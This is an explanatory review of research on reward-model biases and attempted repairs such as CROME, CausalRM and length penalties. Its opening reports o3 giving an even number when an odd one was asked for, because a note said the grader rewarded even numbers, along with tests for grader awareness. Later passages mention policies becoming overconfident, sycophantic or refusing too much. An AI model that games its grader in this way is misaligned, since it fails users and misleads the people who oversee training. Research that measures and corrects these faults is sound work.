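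Models sometimes write this reasoning out. When asked for an odd number, one late version of o3 gave an even one because a stray note said the grader rewarded even numbers. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late versions reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitor of internal activations detected signs of grader awareness about 5% of the time, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A model can think about its grader and still do what the user asked, so awareness alone is not reward-seeking.

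The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not look for. They had to revise the documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so they warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model isn't a reward-seeker or that the set-up doesn't suit it.

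### An attempted replication

That warning applies to the first public attempt to repeat the experiment on another family of models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports the attempt, which was made during ARENA, a training course in AI alignment engineering. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and did not find the effect.

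The result is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model noticeably more reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about o3, whose training may have differed from Olmo's in length, tasks and graders. The Olmo models may also have failed to absorb or apply the beliefs in the documents. vigji released the documents, the trained adapters and every test output, so other researchers can investigate this. So far, there is one positive result from a company's private training run and one negative result from an open model.

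### Which traits training favours

The conflicting results do not settle what makes reinforcement learning favour one trait over another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to measure these pressures instead of relying on verbal arguments. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

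The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. As a simplified example, suppose a developer divides 10,000 training updates evenly among environments. A strategy that works in only one environment gets 1,000 updates if there are 10 environments, but only 10 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works in every environment benefits from all 10,000 updates in both cases, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

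If o3's training was more varied than Olmo's, this prediction could help explain why the two models gave different results, but neither study tested that. Besides reward-seeking, varied training favours careful reasoning and attention to what the user wants, which also work in many environments. A model can learn to do well in all of those environments without ever considering its grader.

As long as the reward is accurate, a policy that tries to do what the user wants scores as well as one that tries to do what the grader rewards. But where the reward is wrong, for example where a reward model scores a long, mistaken answer above a short, correct one, the policy that works out what the grader rewards scores higher. Reward errors therefore teach particular bad habits and also give reward-seeking an advantage it would not have under an accurate reward.

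## Attempts to repair reward models and their effect on policies

OpenAI removed the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins only after it had affected several models. Other researchers have tried to prevent such errors by making reward models respond to the causes of human preferences. Some add training pairs that isolate a cause, or pairs that give no reward for attractive but irrelevant features. Others restrict which parts of a reward model's internal representation can be used to compute the score. Both kinds of repair have raised benchmark scores, and a few studies have also trained policies with the repaired models. But a repair can weaken one bias and strengthen another without benchmarks showing it.

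### Pairs that isolate a cause

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROME, a method that adds two kinds of synthetic pair to ordinary preference data. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) lists the qualities that should decide how good an answer to each prompt is, such as accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites answers from the dataset, changing one quality at a time and as little else as possible. It either improves the rejected answer or worsens the preferred one, and the better version of each answer gets the "preferred" label.

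In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The rejected answer names greenhouse gas emissions and changes in land use. Gemini rewrites this answer twice, once to make it more accurate and once to make it more concise. The first rewrite adds how each cause works, for instance that darker surfaces absorb more radiation, and the second trims the wording. Each rewrite forms a pair with the original and counts as the better answer. Because the first is longer than the original and the second is shorter, a reward model can't rank both pairs correctly by length.

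The other kind of pair keeps the answers and changes the question. Suppose the original answer about global warming and its more accurate version now follow a question about RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither version is any use, so the pair gets a tie label. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

tie loss = −½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

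This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers' scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when one answer leads by 2 points. CROME adds it to the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the original and rewritten pairs during training. It keeps only the synthetic pairs that a standard reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The formula used earlier for swapped questions, r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x, y), helps explain the effect of the ties. Neither answer fits an unrelated question, so m(x, y) should be about the same for both. Equal scores then require equal b(y), an answer's appeal regardless of the question. CROME can therefore weaken a preference for length or formatting without anyone having to specify that preference.

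The ties have two weaknesses. A reward model could learn to recognise mismatched answers and give them all the same score, yet still favour longer answers when they fit the question. The tie label also treats as irrelevant some qualities, such as politeness, that improve an answer to any question.

RRM, which Tianqi Liu and others published in 2024, adds pairs that contain one answer to the prompt and one answer to a different prompt, and labels the mismatched answer as the loser. This resembles contrast tuning, which used answers to similar prompts. Lamparth and colleagues point out that RRM's guarantee of removing spurious features depends on an assumed causal diagram and on the rule that an answer written for another prompt always loses.

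### How well CROME works

Srivastava and colleagues used UltraFeedback to train reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. The table shows the models' accuracy. reWordBench changes the text of RewardBench in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. The last row covers 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one.

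| Test | Standard reward model | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| Correct answer much shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

The result for short correct answers suggests that the ties did more than teach the model to recognise mismatches, because every answer in that comparison belongs to its question. But the models in the table compare two answers directly. For ordinary reward models, which score one answer at a time, CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench was 2.0 points rather than 5.3.

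The gains were also smaller on RewardBench 2, where CROME scored 63.6%, RRM 62.0% and the standard model 58.0%. On precise instructions, CROME did slightly worse than the standard model (31.9% against 33.8%). Following precise instructions is part of fitting an answer to its request, so CROME doesn't seem to have improved every kind of fit.

The 2025 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* mainly reported benchmark scores and best-of-n selection. The 2026 version adds trained policies. Each reward model labelled pairs of a Gemma policy's own answers, and the policy was then trained on those labels with direct preference optimisation. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The adjusted win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. ODIN is an older method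 that learns separate scores for quality and length.

| Reward model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Answer length relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.7% | 52.4% | 100% |
| ODIN | 38.5% | 41.5% | 52% |
| RRM | 79.6% | 56.2% | 106% |
| CROME | 78.5% | 59.9% | 96% |

CROME had the best adjusted win rate, though RRM did slightly better without the adjustment. ODIN nearly halved answer length but lowered both win rates, so removing a correlate can reduce quality. CROME also did well in best-of-32 selection, where GPT-4 rated its choice better than the standard reward model's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%. Language models judged these comparisons, but CROME also led consistently in selecting solutions to school mathematics problems, which can be checked against a correct answer.

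### Splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes CausalRM, which needs neither rewritten answers nor a list of causes. A reward model normally computes the score from a single vector h that represents the prompt and answer. CausalRM converts h into two smaller vectors and computes the score from only one of them, z_c, which is meant to hold the causes of preference. The other, z_nc, is meant to hold irrelevant features such as length. The training objective has five parts:

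loss = L_pref + λ₁ × L_KL,c + λ₂ × L_rec + λ₃ × L_KL,nc − λ₄ × L_adv

- L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with scores computed from z_c.
- L_KL,c charges for the information in z_c, so that it keeps only what helps to predict choices.
- L_rec is the squared error when a decoder rebuilds h from z_c and z_nc together. It stops the model from simply discarding information.
- L_KL,nc is the same kind of information charge for z_nc.
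- L_adv is the Bradley–Terry loss of an extra scorer that sees only z_nc. The scorer learns to reduce this loss while the encoder learns to increase it, which removes anything from z_nc that predicts the choices.

None of these losses separates causes of human preferences from features that reliably correlate with them. Information about length was supposed to go into z_nc, but if length predicts which answer people choose, L_adv pushes that information out of z_nc and L_pref favours keeping it in z_c. Only the penalty on information in z_c discourages encoding length there, and it applies equally to real causes.

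CausalRM was still less affected by a planted correlate than this analysis would suggest. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained reward models on the altered data. In the test set, the phrase appeared equally often before preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training and testing on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM.

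It fell by only 4.0 points for InfoRM, an earlier method that penalizes information but doesn't split the vector. The information penalty may therefore account for most of the improvement. The paper presents this as a test of sycophancy, but the phrase doesn't agree with anyone's opinion, so the result is weak evidence about flattery.

The researchers also trained policies with PPO. For mathematics, they started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured how often the trained policy's final answer was right. The "familiar" problems come from GSM8K and MATH, the sources of the training data, and the "unfamiliar" problems come from five other collections. GoalRM is another method that changes the reward model's representation.

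| Reward model | Its accuracy on familiar pairs | Policy, familiar problems | Policy, unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

Averaged over three runs, CausalRM's policy beat GoalRM's by 1.5 points on familiar problems and 1.1 on unfamiliar ones. These gaps are a little over twice the typical variation between runs, so the gains are small but probably real. CausalRM's policy beat the standard reward model's by more than 6 points. In dialogue, a language model judging answers to familiar kinds of prompt preferred CausalRM's policy in 42% of comparisons and GoalRM's in 16%.

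InfoRM's results are a reason not to judge a repair only by the bias it was tested on. The reward model resisted the planted phrase well in dialogue, and its accuracy in mathematics was within two points of the standard model's. But the policy trained on it in mathematics lost 19 points on familiar problems, and the learned reward moved sharply away from the policy's true accuracy during training. CausalRM's tests for length bias and the planted phrase also used fixed sets of answers, so they don't show whether policies trained on it became wordier or more flattering.

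### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one spurious feature can shift a policy towards another, which they call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward that penalises length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They ran the training four times for each value of λ. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and here the model also stated how likely each answer was to be right. The last row gives the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% would mean that its confidence didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

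| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers more confident than wrong ones | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. Training without it left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the decline. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair had worked.

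Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging because it adds words, and that reward models, as Fein and colleagues found, already favour confident answers. They found no significant change in how often the policy gave way when a user objected to its answer.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the penalty harmed accuracy than that the policy replaced length with confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of them. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident answers. The penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered the score by 8 points, while invented details, one of the biases that Wang and colleagues found in the same reward model, raised it by about 2.5. The policy may have dropped useful content along with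 the padding.

Most results at λ = 4 did not differ statistically significantly from those without a penalty. At λ = 8, the average TriviaQA accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 52%. All the runs used the same policy, reward model and set of prompts.

A re-evaluation by Miao and others, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. Quality still declined late in training when they used a similar length penalty with three other policies. The remaining problem was excessive refusals, although the researchers showed this only through examples.

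### Possible outcomes of a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the repaired reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one shifted.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
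| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

By this classification, the length penalty at λ = 8 was a harmful substitution, because accuracy fell and confidence rose. If confidence had stayed the same, it would have been an overcorrection.

A repair can overcorrect because it is too strong or because the feature it targets was partly useful. Developers can tell which by applying the repair at several fractions of its full strength. If a weaker repair produces a better policy than the original, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the repair is removing something that contributed to quality. For example, a penalty on length might remove information the user needs.

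The category can also depend on whose choices developers use to estimate the bias. A length correction fitted to people's choices may differ from one fitted to a language model's, because people and language models can associate length with different qualities.

### Why a fixed set of answers isn't enough

Most benchmarks test reward models on answers written in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't distinguish a successful repair from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if it includes the true quality of every answer.

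The proof uses answers with three features, for example length, confidence and correctness. True quality is correctness alone. The original reward adds up all three, and the repaired reward leaves out length. In the fixed test set, the features are uncorrelated.

The same reward model can serve policies whose own answers have different correlations. The proof considers four reference policies with normally distributed features, each with a variance of 1. Under the formula for the optimal policy, leaving length out of the reward changes the average of each other feature by

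−(its correlation with length) / β

With β at 1, the four policies end up in four different categories:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
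| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length makes a policy more accurate if its long answers tend to be wrong and less accurate if they tend to be right. In the second case, the reward for length had been favouring correct answers by accident, as in the earlier example with four kinds of answer.

All four cases have the same test answers, true quality ratings, and scores before and after the repair, so any benchmark computed from these gives the same result for all four. Adding another category of test question doesn't help, because the benchmark would still measure the test answers rather than the policy's answers.

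Confidence falls in the third row, a change many developers would welcome. The definition counts a shift in either direction as substitution, so the label doesn't always mean the policy has developed a new flaw.

The proof does not apply when the test answers come from the reference policy and β is known. Developers can then reweight the answers with the formula for the optimal policy and estimate what training would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely writes, which is often where reward errors do the most damage.

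Benchmarks can still be useful, because the proof shows only that they can't guarantee a result. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Xueru Wen and others trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy labels. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy's quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

Developers can get the missing information by testing the trained policies' own answers. They can compare average quality and the average of each spurious feature before and after the repair, and these averages define the category. Developers still need a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of features to track, and the test can't rule out shifts in features that aren't on the list.

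Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n or a short round of reinforcement learning from at least two different starting models, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. These features are often correlated. In 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although it didn't measurably do so in the Llama experiment.

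### Published repairs under the same test

The researchers also retested a length correction by Huang and others. It fits a smooth curve to reward scores against length, then subtracts the curve from the scores. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 over the whole set of answers.

A policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose that requests for essays get longer answers and higher scores than requests for definitions, but length doesn't affect the scores of answers to the same request. Scores will still rise with length across the whole dataset. Subtracting this trend from the scores introduces a bias against longer answers to the same request.

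The table shows the correlation among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the best-of-n answer chosen with corrected scores over the one chosen with uncorrected scores, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation with length, before | Correlation with length, after | Win rate of corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | +0.17 | +0.05 | 50.4% |
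| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% |

After the correction, all four newer reward models penalised length, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one, whether that had favoured or penalised length. The effects on win rates were small and mixed. On school mathematics problems, the correction lowered the AllenAI model's best-of-n accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

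A method by Fein and colleagues did better. It finds and removes a direction in the reward model's internal representation that distinguishes long answers from short ones to the same prompt. This brought the correlation closer to zero for all five models and improved the win rate for four, but the AllenAI model's win rate fell to 46.2%. Neither retest involved training a policy.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning, including the one by Fein and colleagues, who are partly the same researchers. None reported enough evidence to establish a successful repair:

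- Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the retests.
- Twelve found that quality improved in the policy's own answers, but did not report how a stated list of other spurious features had changed.
- Thirteen did not measure the repair's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

No paper in the survey measured confidence in the policy's answers, although the Llama experiment suggests that a length penalty can affect it. Requiring that measurement is a demanding standard, and the repairs may have worked even though no paper met it. In the twelve papers that found better answers, the policies may also have picked up a habit that the researchers didn't measure. That may be acceptable if quality really improved.

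CROME, one of the twelve, tested policy answers for quality, length and refusals of harmless requests. In best-of-n selection, the refusal rate was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher with CROME than with the standard reward model.

### Who decides what counts as a cause

Causal methods could in principle avoid substitution, because a reward model that responded only to real causes would not replace one spurious feature with another. But these methods depend on identifying the causes correctly. CROME uses a language model to identify them, and its results vary with how well that model does. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the model's lists with five features that are often spurious (emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice), performance on RewardBench dropped significantly. Using a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B, in place of Gemini lowered accuracy from 87.8%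 to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 73.1% to 67.9% on reWordBench, though both results were still better than RRM's.

CROME's reward model scored 2.9 points higher on RewardBench than Gemini itself, so the method does more than copy Gemini's judgement. But it assumes that people would prefer a version that Gemini has improved. UltraFeedback's original labels also come from a language model, so these experiments never compare the reward model with human choices. They show that the reward model is more sensitive to what Gemini identifies as important, which may differ from what matters to people.

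Unlike RATE, CROME compares an original answer with a single rewrite, so the side effects of rewriting don't cancel out. But Gemini writes both the improved and the spoiled versions, so its style appears in both winning and losing answers. This should at least stop the reward model from simply favouring that style.

ReCouPLe takes the causes from people's stated reasons. This fits human preferences more directly, but people don't always know or mention what influenced them. CausalRM doesn't specify any causes, so its objective can't exclude a correlate that predicts the labels well.

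Swapping questions, as CROME and RRM do, doesn't require a list of spurious features, but it assumes that these features stay attractive when the question changes. A long answer stays long whatever the question, but flattery depends on the prompt. An answer that praises a user's opinion of modern art no longer flatters anyone when the question is about RS232, so labeling it as tied with another answer can't teach a reward model to ignore flattery.

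CROME could still discourage flattery if its language model listed honest disagreement as a quality of good answers and wrote training pairs for it. But language models may be poor at recognizing this quality, since the chatbot judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study favored sycophantic answers much more than people did.
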